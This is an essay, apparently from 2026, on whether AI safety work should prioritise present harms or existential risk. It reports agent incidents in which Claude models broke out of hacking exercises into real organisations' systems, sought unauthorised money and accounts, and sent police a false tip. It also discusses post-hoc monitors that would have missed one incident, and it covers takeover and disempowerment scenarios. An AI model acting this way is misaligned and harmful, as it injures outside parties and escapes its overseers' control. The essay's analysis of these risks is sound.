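# Mundane AI harms and existential risk: which the AI safety community should put first, and whether one coalition can hold both

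## The two kinds of concern and how the quarrel began

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) work on damage that it already does or will probably do soon, such as fraud, hacking and discrimination. Others work on the possibility that much more capable AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Both groups want governments and companies to act, but since 2023 they have argued in public, often angrily, over which concern should come first.

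Mundane harms are familiar kinds of damage caused by AI (fraud, hacking, manipulation, discrimination, job loss, injury to users) that are happening now or likely to happen soon. They can be serious, as wrongful arrest is. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna listed it first among existing dangers in Scientific American in 2023, along with deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers out of wages.

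Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control over its future, so humanity could survive an existential catastrophe. A widely used definition, quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently or drastically curtail its potential." In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, the story the experts told most often begins with someone building an AI agent (a program that pursues goals by taking actions) whose goals differ from its operator's. The agent may behave well for a time so that nobody modifies it. It then seizes control of the world, because power helps with almost any goal. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct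 or stop such a system. Some experts worry more about accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms interact and build up to a catastrophe.

Each concern has a community around it. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who came together mainly around catastrophic and existential risk. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it back to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. He at first wanted superhuman intelligence as fast as possible, and only later came to fear it. His blog grew into LessWrong, an online forum where people took the danger seriously years before most others did. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason, brought funding. Its largest AI funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made AI risk an official focus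 in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds.

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and campaigners who came together mainly around discrimination, labour, surveillance and accountability in AI systems already in use. It is the younger of the two communities. Justen dates it to the mid-2010s, when researchers found racial bias in facial recognition and in software that courts used in sentencing. Timnit Gebru, a leading figure, studied bias in AI systems at Google until the company fired her in 2020. She and Margaret Mitchell worked on "model cards", standard documents describing an AI model, which many developers now publish.

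### 2023: two public texts and the first replies

The quarrel reached a wide audience with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 22, 2023. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

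The letter covered more than loss of control. Two of the four dangers it presented as questions were propaganda and the automation of jobs. The institute also asked for watermarks to identify synthetic media, legal liability for harm, and public institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption. It cited the AI ethics community as support. The first work in its list of references was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues.

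Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major did not welcome the support. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them two years earlier, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful parts. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. The four also distrusted the institute behind the letter. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they called it "longtermist", meaning that it gives great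 moral weight to people who might live in the far future, and tied it to dreams of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell's moral objection: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute denied that it was ignoring present harms. It named discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and concentrated economic power as serious problems, cited its support for the European Union's AI Act, and described present and future harms as "not mutually exclusive challenges."

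Part of the dispute was about who gets to speak. On May 8, 2023, sixteen women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, objected in a letter that journalists relied on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain what AI might do, according to the Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023). The heads of the largest AI companies were among the signers of a statement published three weeks later.

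This was the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published on May 30 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signers held that preventing extinction by AI ought to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested one sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. This worked, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the same release the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that the world was already grappling with. But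 the statement mentioned neither, and it gave the AI ethics community much less to agree with than the March letter had.

The teaching and research group fast.ai published one reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the next day. The reply argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the executives among them should shut down their data centres. If they did not believe this, why was extinction as urgent as a war or a pandemic already under way?

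Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected other reactions from the following weeks. The law professor Ryan Calo answered that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality, the decay of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI policy, called the Statement regulatory interference and suspected that its real target was the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. In June the journal Nature sided with the critics. Its *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* blamed doomsday talk for feeding an arms race between nations and for letting a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023) wrote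 a rebuttal, *Nature and the Machines*, within weeks.

These replies gave rise to the claim that attention to existential risk is a distraction, reducing the attention, money or political effort that mundane harms receive. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a careful early version of this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They reasoned that governments pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction a "global priority" must take away from work on privacy, cybersecurity and the treatment of workers. The claim is empirical, and researchers have since tested it in experiments, but the 2023 replies mostly assumed it. They also combined it with other complaints. Sætra and Danaher count five in all: that the risk is speculative, that the warnings divert attention, that they are a tactic to avoid regulation, that they hold back AI's benefits, and that they feed hype.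 A reader can accept any one of these without accepting the others.

Not everyone took a side. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* describes a statement on AI harms signed by both Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind. Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser in the Biden White House, shared the statement, commenting that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warranted urgent attention.

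### Is the split a "false binary"?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, gave the best-developed case that the two camps are largely a caricature. They describe two stereotypes, whose names they capitalize, and argue against both. The stereotypical "Ethics" person cares about social harms, traces them to social causes and rejects talk of powerful AI as hype, while the stereotypical "Alignment" person cares about extinction, sees it as a technical problem and believes the hype.

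Part of their argument is about terminology. "Near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels, since discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and failures of control could do serious damage within a decade. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it harms. Some in AI ethics also use "existential" for threats to the existence of a particular community. The rest of the argument is about substance. Both camps doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, see competitive pressure as a root cause of harm, and support many of the same policy proposals. Many people also fit neither stereotype, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, and much of the world outside the rich countries. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had earlier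 counted three groups instead of two, and Sætra and Danaher had called the division into two camps arbitrary.

Bristow and colleagues are plainly right about the number of camps, and the politics of 2025 and 2026 have strengthened their case. But "false" is too strong, because they themselves name the probability of uncontrollable AI as arguably a root difference between the camps. The AI safety community generally thinks that, if progress continues, people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control, while the AI ethics community generally thinks this is negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. Two people who differ that much will rank the same two grant proposals in opposite order, however many policies they agree on and however politely they argue. Bristow and colleagues also expect progress for one camp to be progress for the other. They infer this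 from the overlap in aims and do not test it, and they list whether the two camps compete for resources among the questions still in dispute. Parts of their account are also hard to check because they withheld some of their references, partly to protect individuals.

They also observed in 2024 that the divide had not yet become entirely a matter of mainstream party politics. Partisan divisions have since emerged, and they cut across the original divide.

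### Who stands where in late 2026

Existential risk was prominent at the international AI meetings of 2023 and 2024, but by the Paris summit of February 2025 policymakers had turned to other things. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed the shift because resources were scarce and other AI risks more urgent. Existential risk has since returned to the debate, partly because people inside the AI companies have raised it. In September, Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, reported on warnings from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, after the resignation of one of them, Jacob Coxon, drew wide attention.

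Several company leaders signed the Statement and went on building the technology it warned about. Amodei believes that AI could wipe out humanity unless companies and governments guide it carefully. Prominent investors in OpenAI call such fears misplaced and say that slower progress would condemn millions of people to needless suffering. Critics suspect the worried executives of a commercial motive. Bristow and colleagues explain that talk of extinction could serve such a motive by making a product sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and steering regulators away from copyright and surveillance. Even if all of this is true, the danger could still be real.

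Accelerationists reject both kinds of concern, at least as grounds for regulation. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began on Twitter in late 2022 with the idea that humanity should speed up AI. Fewer people use the label now, but Justen finds that the outlook survives in the "Tech Right", whose best-known figures are the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Its members fear that large companies will use safety rules to shut out small ones and that delay will hold back cures and inventions. They have considerable influence on federal policy. In The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026), a White House spokesman said the administration's policy was "to sustain American A.I. dominance." Yet the White House's March 2026 policy framework also calls on AI services to protect children, which is a mundane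 concern.

The populists are newer to the argument. On the right they include Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, and The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists their worries as lost jobs, vast power held by a tiny elite, and the effects on children and local communities. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders complains that Congress has barely discussed where AI is heading. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes him as a lonely voice, because much of the left dislikes AI but gives it little thought. Bannon and Hawley joined Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in opposing a plan to penalise states that regulated AI, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

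The mood outside Congress is more hostile. Qureshi (2026) interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun about "AI populists", who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. Most of them protest and vote against data centres. A few people have turned to violence. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and someone fired shots at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

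According to Justen, the AI ethics community has merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, which has added water use, energy use and copyright to the older worries about bias and labour. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton hold another sceptical position, that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity was but not a looming superintelligence. Many people cite them, but no movement has formed around the idea.

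### The dispute inside the AI safety community

The AI safety community has internal divisions as well as outside critics. It has never agreed on what to do first, or even on what the danger looks like. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven of the 17 experts accepted the takeover story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Some instead expected extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Asked about their own movement's mistakes, they mentioned insularity, too much theory, and putting people off with strange or extreme views. Some thought the movement was wrong to support the leading AI companies, and some thought it was wrong to campaign for a pause. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and very pessimistic group that many of those interviewed criticised. A fuller sample might well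 have shown a wider range of views.

The sharpest disagreement is over Anthropic, which senior staff left OpenAI to found in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. People close to Yudkowsky see a company building the dangerous technology it warns about. People close to Open Philanthropy tend to see a cautious developer that can do safety research on the most advanced models, press its rivals to adopt better standards, and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. This second group also has financial and career ties to Anthropic. Justen notes that Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025.

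The AI safety community has also taken up mundane harms. Many people joined it after 2023, bringing worries about job loss, child safety, and the concentration of power in a few firms. The safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, whose letter set off the quarrel, announced that it would work with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Some in the community see such work as a step toward controlling more powerful systems, while others fear that it uses up time they do not have. The two groups may agree on how bad the worst outcome would be and still disagree about how soon it could come, by what route, and whether fixing today's products makes it any less likely.

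## Where mundane harm ends and existential risk begins

People often describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term risks, but those terms combine five distinctions: when a harm comes, how severe it is, whether people can reverse it, how good the evidence for it is, and whether someone misuses an AI system or the system itself goes wrong. An ordinary fraud comes soon, hurts a limited number of people, can be compensated, leaves records, and begins with a criminal. In the takeover scenario, the harm comes later, affects vast numbers of people, can't be reversed, has little direct evidence behind it, and begins with the AI system itself. Many harms resemble fraud in some of these ways and takeover in others.

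When these harms arrive depends on how fast AI improves, which nobody knows. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) ordered harms by how capable a system must be to cause them. In March 2025 Carlini thought that mass phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people out of money or passwords) needed models little better than those available. Mass surveillance needed slightly better models, mass unemployment much better ones, and human extinction even better ones, which makes extinction "just another point on the same spectrum." This is a sensible way to think about capability, but more severe harms do not always require more capable systems. For example, a permanent dictatorship might need only the surveillance that Carlini placed near the bottom of the spectrum.

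Grey and Segerie (2025) sort harms into three levels of severity in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Individual and local harms affect particular people or places. Catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more, but humanity can eventually recover. Existential harms allow no recovery. Grey and Segerie class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as catastrophic rather than existential. Whether humanity as a whole can recover is also the best test for separating existential risk from everything else. The other contrasts matter a great deal when deciding what to work on, but they don't determine whether a risk is existential.

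Evidence is usually better for harms that have already happened. The public AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, while no such record can exist for extinction. But the evidence for a current harm can also be weak. AI already produces disinformation cheaply, yet the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, judged it plausible that disinformation campaigns had so far had little effect on election results.

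The contrast between misuse and malfunction leaves out systemic risk, where harm comes from the way many people and systems interact and no single one of them is to blame. Grey and Segerie treat this as a third category of cause, alongside misuse and misalignment (an AI system pursues something other than what people wanted). Even three categories are too few, because they cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any one category.

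### Four hard cases

| Case | When | How severe | Can people reverse it? | Evidence | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms one teenager | Now | One person and a family | Not if the teenager dies | Chat logs, though lawyers may dispute what caused the harm | The system, with nobody intending harm |
| An AI-assisted attack shuts hospitals | Now or soon | A region or a country | The computers, yes; the deaths, no | Strong for attacks on hospitals, less so for AI's share in them | Misuse |
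| A government uses AI to entrench itself | Starts now, may last for generations | One country, perhaps many | Unknown | Strong for surveillance, none for permanence | Misuse by people in power |
| An AI agent leaves a test and enters outside systems | 2026 | A few organisations so far | Mostly | Detailed, but largely from the developers | Human error and the system's own behaviour |

Suppose a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to self-harm, and the teenager dies. The loss is permanent, but a permanent harm is existential only when it applies to everyone, and this one leaves humanity's prospects unchanged. The developer may have trained the chatbot to give replies that users like, and the chatbot may have kept a vulnerable user talking in a way nobody wanted. Grey and Segerie call this sort of failure specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the objective its makers wrote down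 but violates what they meant. The harm is mundane in scale, but its cause is misalignment, which is also the central fault in AI takeover scenarios. The case counts against treating misalignment as a worry only for the distant future, but it doesn't show that extinction is near, because harms with similar causes can differ greatly in scale.

The WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which did not involve AI, cost £92 million by the official estimate that Bales quotes, and the service recovered. AI could make such attacks more frequent and severe. Bales also notes that hospitals could shut because an AI system in critical infrastructure fails, without any attack. Patients would suffer the same harm, but the remedies would differ because catching criminals does not fix a faulty system.

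AI used for government repression could pose an existential risk even if it does exactly what its owner wants. Surveillance used to require many people, and Carlini points out that any of them might find the work wrong, refuse to do it, or tell the press. AI can do the work without them. Carlini's example was the US government's stated plan, in early 2025, to use AI to search for "pro-Hamas" students to deport. A regime that automated its police and army could also stop worrying about mutiny. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition Bales uses, counts a permanent and dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Whether a repressive government qualifies depends on how long it could last and how far it could spread, and nobody can determine either by examining the technology.

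### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that versions of its model Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes agents at both companies as having broken out of testing environments, which fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Claude was taking cybersecurity exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026). In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

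The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience. It had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

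In October Anthropic disclosed further, smaller incidents from evaluations and from its own staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data, and getting around limits in one of Claude's own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, reported in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip that described seeing someone in the area, though it could not have seen anyone. Anthropic judged that these incidents had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions it reported earlier.

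One reading is that all this was ordinary bad security, a familiar mistake with a known remedy. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* blames a misconfiguration for the four intrusions and rejects the idea that a model decided to break out. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. In its assessment of September 9, Anthropic said the intrusions would not have happened if someone had isolated the hacking exercises from the internet as intended. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

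But The Next Web is wrong to say that Claude believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic had suggested the same in July, but withdrew the suggestion in the assessment The Next Web was covering. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, editing the evidence the models saw to test whether their actions changed. When Claude Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that the network was real, it acknowledged possible harm more but changed its behaviour little, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise covered the company. An internal research model did stop once it worked out that its targets were real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Anthropic now attributes the intrusions to what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

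These incidents were security failures that did modest, mundane harm. They are also early evidence about loss of control, because they happened when a developer's own models ignored signs of harm in order to finish a task. The models acted against the wishes of the people running the tests, but people could still correct them, and to some extent have. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

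Some of the details bear on whether correction will keep working. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One of its newer monitoring methods, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Mythos 5 also looked for money and accounts that nobody had given it, because they would help with the exercise. This is a small, clumsy instance of the power-seeking in the takeover story, but there was no sign of a goal that outlasted the task. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own products, although the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

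European regulators have not had to choose between the two readings. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to the Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible,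 said more broadly that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

### How many harms could add up to one catastrophe

None of the four cases is an existential catastrophe on its own, but such harms can contribute to what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by superintelligent AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a serious problem.

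The process has four steps. First, different AI systems cause local damage in different places. Second, the damage spreads along existing connections, just as a trading error can set off automated responses across a financial market. Third, damage from separate sources combines and grows. Fourth, the capacity for self-correction shrinks, so each new shock is more likely to make matters worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot restore order because nobody trusts what they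 say, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack resembles the hospital case on a larger scale, and a healthier society might have recovered from it after a week of severe disruption. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to address decisive risk, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies monitoring particular sectors to address accumulative risk. She also offers the accumulative hypothesis as common ground between the two camps.

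Bales's polycrisis model is closely related. It assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions, which together rule out the takeover story. Bales then makes three claims. First, AI will cause several distinct harms, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and lower wages. Second, these harms will interact, making the total much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone. Third, the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

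Two harms can illustrate the second claim. Suppose AI makes a few owners extremely rich and also makes disinformation cheap. The owners can pay for disinformation against a tax on their wealth. If it works, they keep the money and can pay for more. Each problem makes the other harder to deal with. Bales argues that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention, not that it is likely, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong, leaving aside possibilities such as AI strengthening cyber defence more than attack. The paper therefore gives a reason to investigate the danger but no estimate of its size.

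Gradual disempowerment needs neither a collapse nor a trigger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a world that could look prosperous throughout. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people more or less what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
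3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

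The argument depends mostly on the second step. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, so businesses have to care what people want and what they can do. States need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more. If governments everywhere came to live on AI profits in the same way, they would have less reason to educate, consult or placate their citizens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to a chain in which capable AI spreads, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive.

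Each AI system in this account may do its job as instructed, so making individual systems obedient, which is much of what AI safety research attempts, would not be enough to prevent the outcome. The obvious political remedies also have drawbacks. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will rely on the state for their living just when it no longer needs them.

### Would people put things right in time?

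All three models could still hold even if there were a lot of doubt about individual harms. Their weakest premise is that people would fail to correct the damage before it became permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues, depressions and world wars, so a model that ends in permanent ruin needs a reason why they wouldn't recover from AI harms.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity going extinct or losing the chance to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region to the whole world and disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but not that they last, and if anything it is an example of recovery. Connection can also help, since an unaffected region can send food, money and engineers to one in trouble. Her 2040 scenario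 simply assumes that recovery fails.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attacks the premise most directly, criticising both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that in both papers, feedback only makes matters worse and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But workers have resisted such threats before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters organised in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also thinks disempowerment is unlikely to be both worldwide and permanent, because the European Union's labour protections and social security could soften the shock of job losses, and China's ruling party could intervene in ways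 the US government would not.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh includes public resistance to surveillance, although in her account governments respond by watching people more closely. Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to whether the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. Resistance also does not guarantee correction. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and explains that early choices can become hard to undo because of sunk costs, routines and the need for everyone to use the same standard. Britain settled its rival railway gauges by law in 1846, for example, and later choices had to fit the result. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and who would defend it politically. Jedlička concludes that the future has many branches, some of them violent, which does not imply that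 society will be safe.

Kulveit and colleagues offer the best defence of the premise. Past corrections worked because the powerful needed ordinary people. Strikes hurt employers who had no other workers, and revolutions succeeded when soldiers refused to shoot. If AI could replace both workers and soldiers, strikes and revolutions would lose their force even if people were angrier than ever. No society has yet been in that position, so past recoveries neither refute nor support the argument. Differences between countries might not protect anyone, because governments that kept humans in charge of their armies and economies could fall behind those that did not.

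This defence works only if AI replaces people across most of the economy and inside the security forces, which is a much stronger assumption than assuming that today's frauds, biases and deepfakes will continue and multiply. Of the hard cases, the entrenched government fits this assumption best, because automated police and soldiers directly replace the people who could refuse. The assumption is much less convincing for disinformation or insecure devices, where the people who suffer keep their power to vote, sue and strike.

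As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. When they wrote, workers' share of US income had stayed close to 60 percent for more than a century, so that indicator showed no general decline. These figures would measure how much influence people had lost, but even a large loss can be reversible. For example, a parliament could respond to a fall in workers' share of income by taxing AI profits.

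Failed attempts at correction would be stronger evidence. A government department might try to withdraw a faulty AI system and find that no remaining staff knew how to do the work. A strike might fail to halt any work. A police force might use machines to carry out an order its officers had refused. If such failures became more common as dependence on AI grew, or if countries took longer to recover from shocks of similar size, the premise would gain real support. Regular success at correction would count against it. So far there is little evidence, and it is mixed. The Senate's refusal to penalise states that regulate AI was a sign that political correction still works, but Anthropic's newer models, though better, still misbehaved in almost a third of trials.

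Kasirzadeh wants monitoring bodies to watch for critical thresholds, beyond which a society could no longer recover, but she does not say how to set them. Until someone sets them in advance, her hypothesis could seem to fit either a decade of successful repairs or a decade of worsening failures.

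## The case for putting mundane harms first

People who would put mundane harms first have five reasons that do not depend on whether those harms could add up to a catastrophe: anyone can check the work, the victims have a claim to it, the tools already exist, the work is useful whatever AI becomes, and it builds skills that will be needed against larger dangers. These reasons rest on different premises, and events in 2026 strengthened some and weakened others.

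### Evidence

The argument from evidence has three premises:

1. People solve problems faster when they can see whether their work is helping.
2. Mundane harms leave traces, such as stolen money, breached computers and court records, so people can see whether a remedy reduced them.
3. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so nobody can see whether work against one is helping.

It follows that mundane harms should come first, at least until there is better evidence about takeover.

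Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, defend a version of the third premise. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether the asteroid was on course to hit. A forecast of nuclear war is different because its uncertainty comes mostly from the unpredictability of events, so more observation would not improve it much.

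Choosing this way favours risks that are easy to measure. Governments took nuclear war seriously without waiting for one. The asteroid example partly undermines the argument, because astronomers could finish measuring years before any impact, while the decisive observation of a hostile AI system might be the disaster itself. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal, by funding research on risks, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and telling researchers what evidence would change policy. That is a good reply, but it supports studying existential risk now and doesn't establish that mundane harms should come first.

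The second premise also needs checking. Hacking and manipulation are two of the most cited mundane harms, and much of the newest evidence about them concerns what AI systems can do rather than the harm they have done.

### How good is the evidence on hacking?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company gave access to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms because it feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic called this arrangement Project Glasswing. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the AI policy think tank IAPS classes it as differential access, in which defenders get a capability before attackers do. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in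 every major operating system and web browser without human help.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirms part of this and reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security professionals were calmer and that some called the wider reaction overblown.

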